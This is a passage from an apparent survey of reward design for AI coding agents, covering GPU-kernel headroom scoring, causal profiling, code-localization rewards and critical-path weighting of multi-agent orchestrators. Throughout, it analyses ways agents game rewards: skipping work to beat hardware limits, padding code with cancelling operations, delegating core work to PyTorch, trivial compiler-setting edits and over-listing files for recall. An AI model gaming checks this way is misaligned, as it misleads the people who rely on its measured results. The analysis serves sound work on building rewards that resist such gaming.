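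The number of operations per byte determines which of the two terms applies. On a graph of speed against this ratio, the limit rises to a corner and then stays flat. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) explains that kernels to the left of the corner are memory-bound, so more bandwidth would speed them up, and kernels to the right are compute-bound. The corner's position depends on the chip. Measured in instructions per small block of memory traffic, it is at 44 on Nvidia's L4 and 8.3 on its GH200, so the same kernel can be memory-bound on the L4 and compute-bound on the GH200.

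The model also explains why the chain in the example can be sped up so much. Suppose it consists of four operations that each spend 1 ms reading an array and writing it back. Only the first read and the last write are necessary, so the whole chain could take as little as 1 ms instead of 4 ms. A convolution does far more arithmetic on each byte, so avoiding memory traffic helps it much less.

These limits can be wrong in either direction. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), also from Nvidia, describes both errors. Its model assumes perfect caching, so if the chip's fast memory is too small to hold all the data a kernel reuses, no real kernel can reach the limit, and the calculation overstates the headroom. A kernel can also beat the limit if it uses less precise numbers than the calculation assumes.

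### Scoring kernels against the limit

SOL-ExecBench is a benchmark of 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the hardware limit. If H is the headroom of a baseline program, t the new kernel's time and t_min the limit, the score is

S = H / (H + t − t_min)

A kernel as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Nvidia's own agents reached a median of 0.732 with the original PyTorch programs as the baseline.

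Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the limit. If PyTorch takes 100 ms, such a kernel takes 10 ms and the limit is below 1 ms. The agent has achieved over 90% of the possible saving, but over 90% of the remaining time is still avoidable. Headroom must be recalculated after each improvement because another part of the program may now have more.

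A threefold speedup removes two thirds of a kernel's original time, and the headroom cannot exceed the original time, so the fraction of headroom reclaimed must be at least two thirds (about 0.67). The range the paper gives for kernels with this speedup, from below 0.2 to above 0.8, therefore cannot be right as stated.

By November 11, 2026, the Amazon system that Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CompoundingKernel* had the leading scores, with 0.823 on single operations, 0.819 on fused operations and 0.910 on low-precision kernels. The baseline was harder to beat by then, because it consisted of programs that agents had already optimized. For a single kernel, a score of 0.823 means that the kernel has removed about 79% of the baseline's headroom.

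In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) combine headroom with share in a benchmark of 30 operations from the company's live AI services. For each operation, they divide the minimum time by the time the agent's kernel takes, then weight the result by the operation's share of GPU time in production. One attention operation accounts for 36% of the weight. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.9%. Without the weights, the two models' median scores were much closer, at 12.9% and 10.4%.

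The gap is wider because the heaviest operations are compute-bound. Opus reached a median of 20.7% of the hardware limit on memory-bound operations but 0.9% on compute-bound ones, where GPT-5.5 reached 7.4%. So the most headroom can remain where a model is least able to use it. An agent that chooses kernels only by headroom might spend all its attempts on ones it cannot yet write.

### Headroom as a reward or a guide

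A trainer could reward a rollout for the fraction of the program's headroom it reclaims. In the example, the headroom is 3.3 ms. The program that fuses the chain and keeps the library convolution reclaims 91% of it, although the profile-share filter would discard that program. The 17.5 ms program gets a negative score under this reward, although the profile-share reward ranks the two programs equally.

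On a single task, however, this reward only rescales the running time. The original time and the limit are the same for every rollout, so under GRPO each rollout would get the same advantage as it would from a reward for milliseconds saved. For the reward to depend on where the agent worked, the trainer must calculate headroom separately for each part. Working on the chain could then earn up to 0.91 and working on the convolution up to 0.09. Both values are fixed in advance, so the agent cannot raise them by writing slow code. But it could still collect the chain's reward by making a pointless edit there, unless the reward also requires a measured gain.

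Qu and colleagues' search rewards speedup over the baseline, rather than using headroom in either of these ways, because the SOL score flattens out at high speedups. If the limit is a tenth of the baseline time, doubling the baseline's speed raises the score from 0.5 to 0.69, but doubling the speed again from fivefold to tenfold raises it only from 0.9 to 1.

Their search also shows how effort can shift away from the problems with the most room for improvement. Across the 235 problems, the agents tended to achieve less improvement where they produced more correct kernels (a correlation of −0.36). They made many attempts at hard problems with little left to gain, while the first 2% of all attempts produced 81% of the total gain.

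Hari and colleagues use the limit to prevent this. Their agent divides the best time so far by the minimum time to get a gap g, then ranks ideas by their estimated speedup relative to their risk. When g is above 5, the agent raises the estimated speedup to the power 1 + log₁₀(g/5), so bold ideas are worth more risk far from the limit. At a gap of 50 the exponent is 2, so an idea that might triple the speed counts as 9 and one that might add 20% counts as 1.44. With GPT-5-mini and a simplified programming language, this guidance raised the average speedup on 59 KernelBench problems from 1.27 to 1.56.

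A second rule stops work on a problem once its kernel is faster than PyTorch and close enough to the limit. That rule and one that stops work when progress stalls together saved 19% to 43% of tokens and kept at least 95% of the average speedup. These figures come from applying the rules to finished runs, so they don't show what agents would have done with the saved tokens.

The limit also helps catch cheating. Hari and colleagues flag any kernel whose runtime is more than 10% below the minimum, since it has probably skipped some of the work. Flagged kernels still need inspection to establish cheating, because some shortcuts are mathematically valid. For example, models often skipped the matrix multiplication in a KernelBench task whose output is always zero, like that of the task in the previous section.

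### Measuring the effect of a speedup before making it

The roofline model estimates how much faster a part of a program could become, but not how much the whole program would gain. Estimating that gain is a separate problem when several threads run at once and wait for one another. Charlie Curtsinger and Emery Berger addressed it in *Coz* (2015) with a method called causal profiling.

Because no tool can make an arbitrary line of code faster on demand, Coz simulates the speedup by slowing everything else down. Each time the chosen line runs, Coz pauses all the other threads, and at the end it subtracts the total length of the pauses from the elapsed time. Suppose a line takes 10 microseconds and runs 1,000 times, and Coz pauses the other threads for 4 microseconds each time. The pauses total 4 ms, and subtracting them gives the time the program would have taken if the line had needed only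 6 microseconds. By varying the line and the length of the pause, Coz estimates how much each possible improvement would speed up the program. It measures the program's speed by how often the program reaches a point that the programmer has marked, such as the completion of a request.

Curtsinger and Berger tried this on SQLite, a widely used database, with many threads inserting rows at once. Coz identified three small functions as worth speeding up. SQLite called them indirectly, by looking up their addresses in a table, and the functions did so little work that the call took up a large part of their running time. Replacing the indirect calls with direct ones made the benchmark about 25% faster.

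An ordinary profiler attributed only about 0.15% of the running time to those functions. By Amdahl's law, deleting them should have made the program no more than about 0.15% faster. But the law holds only if changing one part leaves the time of the others unchanged, and here the threads were competing for locks. An ordinary profile counts the time spent inside a function but not the waiting it causes elsewhere. Coz also predicted that speeding up these functions beyond a certain point would slow the program down, because the threads would then compete for the locks more often.

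Causal profiling would be a more accurate basis for attribution than share of time wherever work overlaps. However, it needs many experiments per program, and for GPU kernels that run one after another it should give the same result as an ordinary profile. It also doesn't show whether an improvement is possible. A causal profiler such as Coz can estimate that doubling the speed of a convolution would save 3 ms even if the hardware allows a saving of only 0.3 ms.

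### Rewarding code that looks fast

All these measures show where the time is spent, but not why the code is slow. An engineer would look for causes, such as threads that read scattered memory addresses. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) base part of the reward on such causes. Their system, CudaPerf, extracts 11 features from a program's text without running it, including whether neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, the number of threads per block and the amount of arithmetic per memory access. A small neural network, trained on pairs of fast and slow programs for the same task, converts the features into a score. Training adds this score to a reward for passing tests and running fast.

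The comparison removes one part of the reward at a time. These are the KernelBench results, with five attempts per task:

| Reward used in training | Correct | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 76% | 3.7 |
| Tests and measured speed only | 84% | 4.3 |
| Both | 93% | 6.41 |

The combination also came first on two sets of tasks that involve translating ordinary C programs into GPU code. This is good evidence that the score helped, although the paper gives only one result per variant and no error bars. The structure-only result is harder to interpret because the model also received compiler errors, failed tests and measured speedups as feedback between attempts.

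A model could write code whose structure looks good but which runs no faster. CudaPerf estimates arithmetic per memory access by counting operators and array accesses in the text. A kernel that adds two arrays has one addition and three accesses, which gives a feature value of 0.08. Adding 23 operations that cancel each other out raises it to 0.96. The compiler may delete these operations, so the program's speed needn't change. Whether the total score rises depends on the network, but the network was trained on programs whose writers had no reason to pad their code. The model also receives its code's feature values between attempts, which would make padding easier to learn.

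The paper also doesn't describe any requirement that a program be correct to receive the structural score. A program that fails one test in five loses 0.4 points, while a correct one that runs no faster than the original gets about zero. If the incorrect program's structural score is more than 0.4 higher, it gets the larger reward. Giving the structural score only to correct programs would fix this, but it wouldn't stop padding.

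### Learning which measurements to read

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it better information about why a kernel is slow. GPU profilers offer hundreds of measurements, and *Less Is More* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which of them an agent should see. Its system, AutoProfiler, learns a decision tree that first checks how busy the arithmetic units and the memory are, then chooses further measurements based on the results. A language model proposes changes to the tree, and the system keeps a change only if the resulting kernels are faster by a set margin.

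On 48 kernels, the average speedup was 1.197 with no profile, 1.215 with randomly chosen measurements, 1.314 with the best fixed set and 1.379 with the learned tree. Choosing the best set for each kernel in hindsight gave 1.573. Some of the gap between 1.379 and 1.573 is probably luck, because the best of several attempts tends to beat a single attempt even if the measurements make no difference.

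Giving the model more measurements did not always help. The speedup was 1.299 with two measurements, 1.370 with four and 1.231 with eight. The extra measurements were chosen at random, so the result shows that irrelevant measurements reduce the speedup, not that four is the best number.

In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further by interpreting the measurements for the model. Their system uses the roofline model to classify a kernel as memory-bound or compute-bound, runs the diagnostic tools suited to that type, and gives the model advice in plain language. On 42 KernelBench tasks, this gave a 125% higher speedup than passing on the raw measurements.

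Both systems score the resulting kernel by its measured speed, so it gets no credit for structure that only looks good. The diagnosis only influences what the model tries next. An agent can therefore benefit from information about causes without being rewarded for appearing to address them.

### Separate rewards for the plan and the code

*TritonRL*, by Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), divides the credit within a single answer. The model first writes a plan for the kernel, then the code. With only one reward, an indexing error in the code would penalize a good plan as much as the code. Woo and colleagues therefore reward the plan's tokens for the measured speedup, capped at 2, and the code's tokens only for correctness. They argue that correct code shouldn't be penalized for carrying out a slow plan. The plan also gets a weight of only 0.1, so that it changes slowly while the model learns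 to implement it.

They compared this split reward with six versions that gave every token the same mixture of the two rewards, using an 8-billion-parameter model and ten attempts per task. On KernelBench Level 1, the model trained with the split reward solved 78% of tasks correctly, against 65% to 75% for the others. It matched PyTorch's speed on 36% of tasks, against 29% to 35%, and was at least twice as fast on 13%, against 11% to 15%. The version rewarded only for speed did slightly better on that last measure. The split seems to have improved correctness more than speed, though each result comes from a single training run.

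Even an impressive plan gets no reward here unless the kernel is correct, and it gets little if the kernel is slow. But nothing checks that the code follows the plan, so if the model plans one optimization and writes a different one that happens to be fast, the plan still gets the credit. The code's tokens are not rewarded for speed.

The split also doesn't prevent the model from leaving the main work to PyTorch. To catch this, Woo and colleagues use a rule-based check and a second language model that reads the code, and they give no reward to kernels that fail either check. On Level 2, their model passed the ordinary tests on 77% of tasks, but only 23% still counted as correct when the checks also required the model to do the core work itself.

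## Rewarding coding agents for finding the right part of a codebase

In a kernel task, the model is given the program it must speed up, but in a repository, which holds all the files of a software project, it must first work out which code to change. The repositories in *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) average 447 files and 170,000 lines, not counting tests. Its expert changes average 131 lines in about four files.

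Some trainers now reward agents for finding the right part of a codebase, mostly in bug fixing. When the task is to speed up code, it is easier to measure how often agents miss the right part, because a profiler can show where an expert's change saved time.

### Benchmarks of repository speedups

*SWE-Perf* and two similar benchmarks start from changes by experts that made popular open-source projects faster. Each benchmark gives the agent the code from before a change and compares the agent's speedup with the expert's. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much the agent learns about where to look.

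*SWE-Perf* has 140 tasks and names the functions to speed up. These are the functions the expert changed in the easier setting, and the functions the timed tests call in the harder one, where the slow code may be in something those functions call. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a performance test for each of 102 tasks and counts a success if the agent's code is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent only a slow workload for each of 498 tasks, so the agent must find both the code to change and the tests that check it.

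Scores on GSO have risen quickly. In May 2025, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, an undated table of later results, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. Some successes may not be genuine, since Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed.

SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, so a ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert. Claude Opus 4.5 led with an average of 0.225 on April 30, 2026, and LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* (2026) gives 0.348 for MiniMax M3 in June. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculate that the median ratio for Opus 4.5 was much higher, at 0.986. The average is lower because the benchmark uses a harmonic mean, which gives very low ratios enormous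 weight. A hypothetical model that equalled the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

On SWE-Perf, the best agent in July 2025 reduced running time by 2.26%, while the experts reduced it by 10.85%. Chen and colleagues found no comparable public results for later agents, and the benchmark may be too unreliable to rank them. When they reran the expert changes on four types of cloud machine, only 11 of the 140 met the benchmark's own standard every time, compared with 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency.

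### Where agents edit and where experts gained speed

Ma and colleagues profiled each workload before and after the expert's change, and before and after the agent's. The time they assign to a function includes the time spent in the functions it calls. If A calls B and B calls C, a saving in C appears in all three. To avoid counting it three times, they selected the deepest functions that had become faster in the files each patch edited, and left out their callers. They ignored any function that saved less than 2% of the expert's total.

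They then measured how much of the time the expert saved came from files and functions where the agent had also saved time. The table covers only patches that passed the tests and made the workload faster, so it omits agents that failed completely.

| Agent | Wrong file | Right file, wrong function | Right function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (SWE-agent) | 37.0% | 33.2% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (OpenHands) | 38.9% | 29.7% | 31.4% |
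| GPT-5 mini (OpenHands) | 44.9% | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (OpenHands) | 45.1% | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (OpenHands) | 48.1% | 27.3% | 24.6% |

SWE-agent and OpenHands are open-source programs that give a model a terminal and a file editor. Agents using either one missed roughly 70% to 75% of the expert's saving, and more of the loss came from choosing the wrong file than from choosing the wrong function within the right file. The agents' savings also tended to be shallower, averaging 3.8 to 4.3 calls below the start of the workload, compared with 4.5 to 4.9 for the experts.

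The function-level figures probably overstate the problem. The formulas, as written, exclude callers from the agent's functions but include them in the expert's total. Suppose the expert saves 4 seconds in function C, and its caller B is in the same file. The expert's total is then 8 seconds, 4 for each function. An agent that makes the same change gets credit only for the 4 seconds in C, so it scores 50%. It would score 100% at the file level, so the wrong-file column is more reliable. All five agents use models from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

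Shetty and colleagues found similar mistakes when they read what agents did on GSO. Between 25% and 30% of failures involved work at the wrong level of the software. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to speed up a NumPy function whose slow part is written in C. It looked through the C files but left them unchanged and overrode the function in Python. In nearly 30% of its attempts, o4-mini made trivial changes, such as altering compiler settings, much like the lazy optimization seen in kernels.

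### Rewarding an agent for naming the right places

A localization reward turns the search into a training task of its own. The agent reads a bug report, explores the repository and hands in a list of files, classes or functions that it thinks need to change. A program compares the list with the places changed in the accepted fix, the one that the project's maintainers adopted. Precision is the share of the named places that are in the fix. Recall is the share of the fix's places that the agent named. F1 combines them:

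F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a fix changed four functions, and the agent named three functions, two of which were among those four. Precision is 2/3, or about 0.67, recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and F1 is about 0.57.

If recall were the whole reward, the agent could simply name everything. In a repository of 447 files where the fix changed four, a list of all the files has a recall of 1. Its precision is only 0.009, though, and its F1 is 0.02. F1 is more tolerant of moderate padding. An agent that names ten functions, including all four correct ones, has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, which again gives an F1 of 0.57. A variant called F2 gives recall more weight:

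F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

It prefers the list of ten, with 0.77 against 0.53 for the list of three.

This difference affects what models learn. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs. Rewarding F2 instead of F1 raised recall for files from 72.7% to 75.8% but cut precision from 64.8% to 47.0%. The model's F1 for files fell from 67.3% to 55.5%, barely above the 55.1% it had before reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for finding the right classes and functions as well as files raised F1 for functions from 9.5% to 13.8% but lowered F1 for files by about two points.

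Other systems return a list of fixed length. *LocAgent* (2025), which lets a model search a graph of the repository, counts a success only if all the places in the fix are among the first k on the list. Used as a reward, this measure would give no credit for finding three places out of four, and it wouldn't penalize wrong entries within the first k. When a fix changes only one file, a five-file list can't have a precision above 20%.

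Whether it is worse to list irrelevant code or to miss relevant code depends on who uses the list. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) argue for precision, because irrelevant code distracts the agent that writes the fix, while that agent can usually find missing code with a few more searches.

### Finding the place and fixing the bug

Sutawika and colleagues gave their agents only a terminal and rewarded them with the sum of three F1 scores, for files, for classes or modules, and for functions. This reward takes little work to compute because training never runs the repositories' code, so nobody has to install their dependencies. On the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 from 49.7% to 68.5% for files and from 13.3% to 36.8% for functions. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 43.1% to 68.6% for files and from 16.1% to 40.3%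 for functions.

The larger model had begun to run out of turns without submitting an answer, so the team added a reward for finishing in exactly four turns, the maximum. This fixed the problem, but it also rewards an agent for using all four turns when two would be enough.

An F1 computed at the end gives every search in a rollout the same credit. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that never saw the right place from one that saw it and failed to name it. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A^2Agent*, found the second problem in over 40% of the failures of every system they compared with their own. Their reward has three parts:

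- At each turn, the agent earns the fraction of the correct places that it has just seen for the first time.
- At the end, it earns F1 for its list.
- It also earns the fraction of the correct places it saw that it then named.

Each turn is compared with turns in other rollouts that came after the same one or two searches. The tools only read the repository, so the same search always returns the same result, but the agent may have seen different things before those searches.

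With an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO reached a file-level F1 of 67.5%. Rewarding new discoveries raised it to 71.0%, and adding the reward for naming what the agent saw and the comparison of similar turns raised it to 73.3%. The first gain may not be due to the reward alone, because Kim and colleagues also used a different update rule, which trains the model to imitate the sampled rollouts and gives better turns more weight.

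Finding the right code more accurately doesn't always lead to many more fixed bugs. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed when a separate model wrote the fix.

| Source of the places | Writer of the fix | Baseline | With the trained model's places | With the accepted fix's places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScout, 14B | 4B agent | 13.4 (no places given) | 17.2 | 19.6 |
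| CodeScout, 14B | 30B agent | 45.2 (no places given) | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| A^2Agent, 4B | 30B model in a fixed pipeline | 31.8 (LocAgent's places) | 38.1 | 45.9 |

The weak 4B agent gained 3.8 points. The 30B agent, which could already search the repository for itself, gained 0.8 points. That is four bugs out of 500 and could easily be chance. The fixed pipeline in the last row works from whatever places it receives, so better places helped it more. Even when the places came from the accepted fix, about half of the bugs remained unfixed.

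These are small models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the best agent's score as 97% as of September 1, 2026, so leading agents must already find a workable place to fix nearly all of these bugs. A localization reward is more likely to help a small, inexpensive model that searches the code for a larger one, or an agent working on harder problems such as repository speedups.

### The accepted fix as the answer key

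A bug often has several good fixes. If a function returns a wrong value, a programmer can correct the function or handle the value where the program uses it. F1 gives no credit for the option the maintainers didn't choose. It also penalizes an agent for naming code it needed to read but not change. *NINJA* (2026), which splits the search between several agents without training a model, points out that existing benchmarks usually count only the edited places as correct, not all the relevant ones.

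The accepted fix still seems to be a good guide on average, since a closer match with it went along with more fixed bugs in both studies above. Trainers can also remove the cases where it is the worst guide. Sutawika and colleagues dropped bugs whose fixes create or delete files, because an agent can't name a file that doesn't exist yet. They also ignored edits to the descriptive text inside functions.

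Chen and colleagues offer some evidence on how much it matters whether an agent speeds up code the way an expert did. On 66 tasks where none of ten agents had matched the expert's speedup, they compared the best agent's type of optimization, such as a better algorithm or less memory use, with the expert's. The agent reached a median of 89.8% of the expert's speedup when the types were the same and 81.1% when they differed. But 11 of the 32 patches that used a different type reached at least 90%. The study compared types of optimization rather than where in the codebase the changes were made, and the comparison leaves out the 384 tasks on which some agent equalled or beat the expert. Still, it suggests that a trainer who treats the expert's choice as the only right answer would penalize many useful patches.

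The opposite error is to reward an agent that finds the right place but does nothing useful there. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert and Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the same function in pandas, a data-analysis library, so both would get a perfect F1 score. The expert avoided a slow data conversion and made the workload 20.5 times as fast, while Claude added a shortcut for data with no missing values and made it 2.3 times as fast.

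Knowing where to work often isn't enough for an agent to succeed. Shetty and colleagues used the experts' changes to write plans for o4-mini that specified which files to edit and how. The model still succeeded on only 5.7% of GSO tasks with a single attempt.

The discovery reward in *A^2Agent* is vulnerable to this problem too. Before discounting, a rollout can earn up to 7 points: 3 for seeing the right files, classes and functions, 3 for F1, and 1 for naming what it saw. An agent that opens everything and names nothing useful would still earn 3 points. Kim and colleagues' agent did not learn to do this. Its searches returned about 40% less text than those of the systems it was compared with, and its F1 went up.

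### Checking whether the test runs the edited lines

A trainer can avoid relying on the accepted fix by running the code. A coverage tracer records which lines a program executes. If a test that fails because of the bug never runs the lines the agent edited, the edit is unlikely to have fixed the bug. SWE-Perf (He et al.) uses this kind of check to select tests, keeping only those that run the code the expert changed. SWE-fficiency (Ma et al.) does the same, though neither benchmark uses the check as a reward.

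A reward for editing tested code would have to handle the same problems as Ma and colleagues' procedure. When Python loads a file, it runs the import statements and the first line of each function definition, even if no test calls the function. An agent could therefore appear to have edited tested code by adding an unused argument to that first line. Ma and colleagues remove these lines from the record of executed lines before comparing it with the edit. Deleted lines can't run, so they check the lines around the deletion instead. They also follow references between files, because the tracer can miss code that a test reaches through a compiled component.

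The check is still loose, because much of a repository's code is shared and an edit to any shared function would pass. In SWE-Perf, the timed tests for a task directly call an average of 30 functions, while the expert changed fewer than eight. In SWE-fficiency, a median of 7,723 tests per task reach the code the expert changed.

A hypothetical bug shows how the signals compare. A shop's program calculates wrong totals because a function that reads prices drops the cents, and the maintainers correct that function.

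| Agent's edit | F1 against the accepted fix | Failing test runs the edit | Test passes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the price function | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Restores the cents in the function that calls it | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a log message to the price function | 1 | Yes | No |
| Rewrites an unrelated export function | 0 | No | No |

Coverage accepts the alternative fix, which F1 rejects, but both signals accept the useless log message. Only the test result separates the two good edits from the two bad ones. The location signals become useful when every rollout in a group fails the test, because the outcome reward is then the same for all of them, while a location signal can still rank the third edit above the fourth. Rewarding location only when the test passes would stop the agent from earning rewards for log messages, but it would also remove the signal on the hard tasks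 where every rollout fails.

For speedups, a profile gives more information than coverage because it shows how much time the edited function takes, not just whether it runs. For bugs, a trainer could undo each of the agent's edits in turn and rerun the test, as in the ablation of code blocks in machine-learning agents. If the agent made only one edit, this adds nothing to the outcome reward, since the test already failed before that edit. If it made several, this can show which were necessary, but it requires an extra test run for each edit.

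## Rewarding work on the critical path

Agents themselves take time to run, apart from the programs they write. Many now make several calls at once to search engines, other tools or copies of themselves. Speeding up a call saves time only if that call is on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent calls.

### Finding the longest chain

Suppose an agent answers a question about a new drug in six calls. It plans for 5 seconds, then starts two searches at once, one for research papers and one for news. It reads the papers when the first search finishes. When both searches have finished, it checks the figures in the news against the papers. It writes the answer after it has finished both the reading and the check.

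Two passes through this graph find the critical path. The forward pass starts at the plan and works out when each call can start, which is when the last call it depends on ends. The paper search ends at 25 seconds and the news search at 17, so the check can start at 25. The reading ends at 40 and the check at 35, so the writing starts at 40 and ends at 50.

The backward pass begins with the writing and works out the longest time from the start of each call to the end of the job. For the writing this is 10 seconds, for the reading 15 + 10 = 25, and for the check 10 + 10 = 20. For the paper search it is 20 seconds plus the larger of 25 and 20, which makes 45. Adding the results of the two passes gives the longest chain through each call:

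| Call | Duration (s) | Earliest start (s) | Longest time from start to end of job (s) | Longest chain through it (s) | Time saved by removing it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Search papers | 20 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 13 |
| Search news | 12 | 5 | 32 | 37 | 0 |
| Read papers | 15 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| Check figures | 10 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| Write answer | 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

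A call is on the critical path if the longest chain through it takes the full 50 seconds. The plan, the paper search, the reading and the writing are all on it. The last column treats a removed call as taking no time. Removing the 20-second paper search saves only 13 seconds, because the longest chain then runs through the news search and the check.

If every second of work costs the same, the cost of the job, unlike its running time, depends on the sum of all six calls, which is 72 seconds. Dropping the news search would cut the cost by a sixth but save no time. Splitting the paper search into four parallel searches of 5 seconds each would cut the time to 37 seconds without changing the cost. A penalty on cost therefore favours graphs with few calls, even if they run one after another, while a penalty on time favours short chains, however many other calls run in parallel.

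### Charging each call for the delay

Shi and colleagues argue that systems trained to save money may settle on graphs that are "narrow and deep". Their system, LAMaS, trains an orchestrator, a small network that selects which operators to run for each question and in what order. An operator is a ready-made unit of work, such as reasoning step by step, choosing the most consistent of several answers, or testing code and repairing it. The operators use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which training doesn't change.

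In the version of January 2026, the operators ran in layers, and only the slowest operator in each layer paid a penalty for the total time. The revised paper, *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a weight for every operator o:

w(o) = ℓ(o) / T

Here ℓ(o) is the longest chain through the operator, which comes from the two passes above, and T is the total time. In the drug example, the four calls on the critical path have a weight of 1, the check has 45/50 = 0.9 and the news search has 37/50 = 0.74. Each operator's reward is then

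R(o) = λ_S × S/S₀ − λ_t × w(o) × T − λ_c × C

S is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, C is the cost of the whole run in dollars, and the three λ values set how much each term counts. Shi and colleagues set λ_t to 0.005. A run of 20 seconds therefore lowers the reward by 0.1 for an operator on the critical path and by 0.05 for an operator with a weight of 0.5.

Only the time penalty differs between operators. All operators in a run get the same credit for a correct answer, because an operator off the critical path may be the one that makes the answer correct. In the drug example, the check adds nothing to the waiting time but might catch a serious error.

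S₀ is the accuracy floor. Without one, an orchestrator could save time by skipping work that the answer needs. Shi and colleagues set the floor to the accuracy that the same orchestrator reaches when its training includes no penalty for time. After each batch of questions, λ_S changes by

0.01 × (1 − batch accuracy / S₀)

If a batch's accuracy is only 80% of the floor, λ_S rises by 0.002, and correctness counts for slightly more in the next update. If accuracy is above the floor, λ_S falls and the time penalty counts for more. The floor applies to average accuracy, so the orchestrator can do worse on some questions if it does better on others.

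LAMaS also has a controller, a second small network that Shi and colleagues train after the orchestrator. Whenever an operator finishes, the controller takes as input the question, how much of the graph is complete, and how closely the answers so far agree. It then outputs whether to skip the operators that haven't started.

### How much the weighting contributes

The older system MaAS trains a similar orchestrator with a penalty for cost but none for time. LAMaS answered questions in 56% to 76% less time than MaAS, with equal or better accuracy. Shi and colleagues also removed parts of LAMaS to see what each contributed. The table gives the average seconds per question:

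| Benchmark | MaAS | LAMaS without a time penalty | LAMaS with the same time penalty for every operator | Full LAMaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.1 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 47.3 | 35.6 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 109.9 | 35.3 | 31.3 | 28.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 49.1 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 14.8 |

Without critical-path weights, LAMaS took 9% to 12% longer and was about a point less accurate. The differences in time are small compared with the variation between runs. On GSM8K, the weights saved 1.2 seconds, while the full system's time had a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds across three runs. On the other three benchmarks, the saving was smaller than the standard deviation. The weights probably help, since they saved time on all four benchmarks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

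The critical-path weights account for between 3% and 9% of LAMaS's speed advantage over MaAS. LAMaS without any time penalty had already closed 89% of the gap on GSM8K, 92% on MATH and 78% on MMLU-Pro, but only 44% on HumanEval. On GSM8K, this version also cost less than a third as much as MaAS, so its speed must come partly from doing much less work, not just from running the same operators in parallel.

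Two simpler changes had larger effects than the weights. Removing the controller made LAMaS 17% to 21% slower. Doubling λ_t to 0.01 cut the time on HumanEval from 21.0 to 13.9 seconds and lowered accuracy by half a point, whereas the weights saved 2.4 seconds there. But a time penalty alone doesn't work well. A version with the same penalty for every operator, no accuracy floor and no controller was only 2% to 11% faster than one with no time penalty, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 66.3% to 60.9%. That version lacks three components, so the result doesn't show which of them protects accuracy.

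### Branches of nearly equal length

The weight is a rough guide to how much time an operator adds. For example, suppose two branches run in parallel. One takes 10 seconds, including 4 seconds for one operator, and the other takes 9.5 seconds.

Every operator on the shorter branch has a weight of 9.5/10 = 0.95 and receives almost the full penalty, yet removing the whole branch would save no time. The 4-second operator on the longer branch has a weight of 1. Removing it would shorten its branch to 6 seconds, but the user would still wait 9.5 seconds for the other branch, saving only 0.5 seconds. The weight also doesn't depend on how long an operator takes. In the drug example, the 5-second plan and the 20-second paper search receive the same penalty.

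Penalizing each operator by the time that removing it would save also has a fault. If both branches took exactly 10 seconds, removing either one would save nothing, so their operators would receive no penalty and training would give no incentive to shorten them, even though shortening both by 4 seconds would save 4 seconds. The revised rule gives high weights to branches that almost determine the total time, which keeps some incentive to shorten all of them. This is a reasonable argument for preferring it to the January rule.

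In theory, training with LAMaS could favour cheap, useless operators off the critical path, because these have lower weights. LAMaS compares each operator's reward with a running average over all operators. In a 20-second run, an operator with a weight of 0.5 loses 0.05 less than one on the critical path, so it comes out ahead even if it contributed nothing to the answer. The cost term doesn't correct this, because it penalises every operator for the run's total cost, regardless of the operator's own. The experiments show no sign of this effect, and the weights lowered costs by 8% to 13% compared with an equal penalty for every operator.

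### Training an orchestrator to delegate

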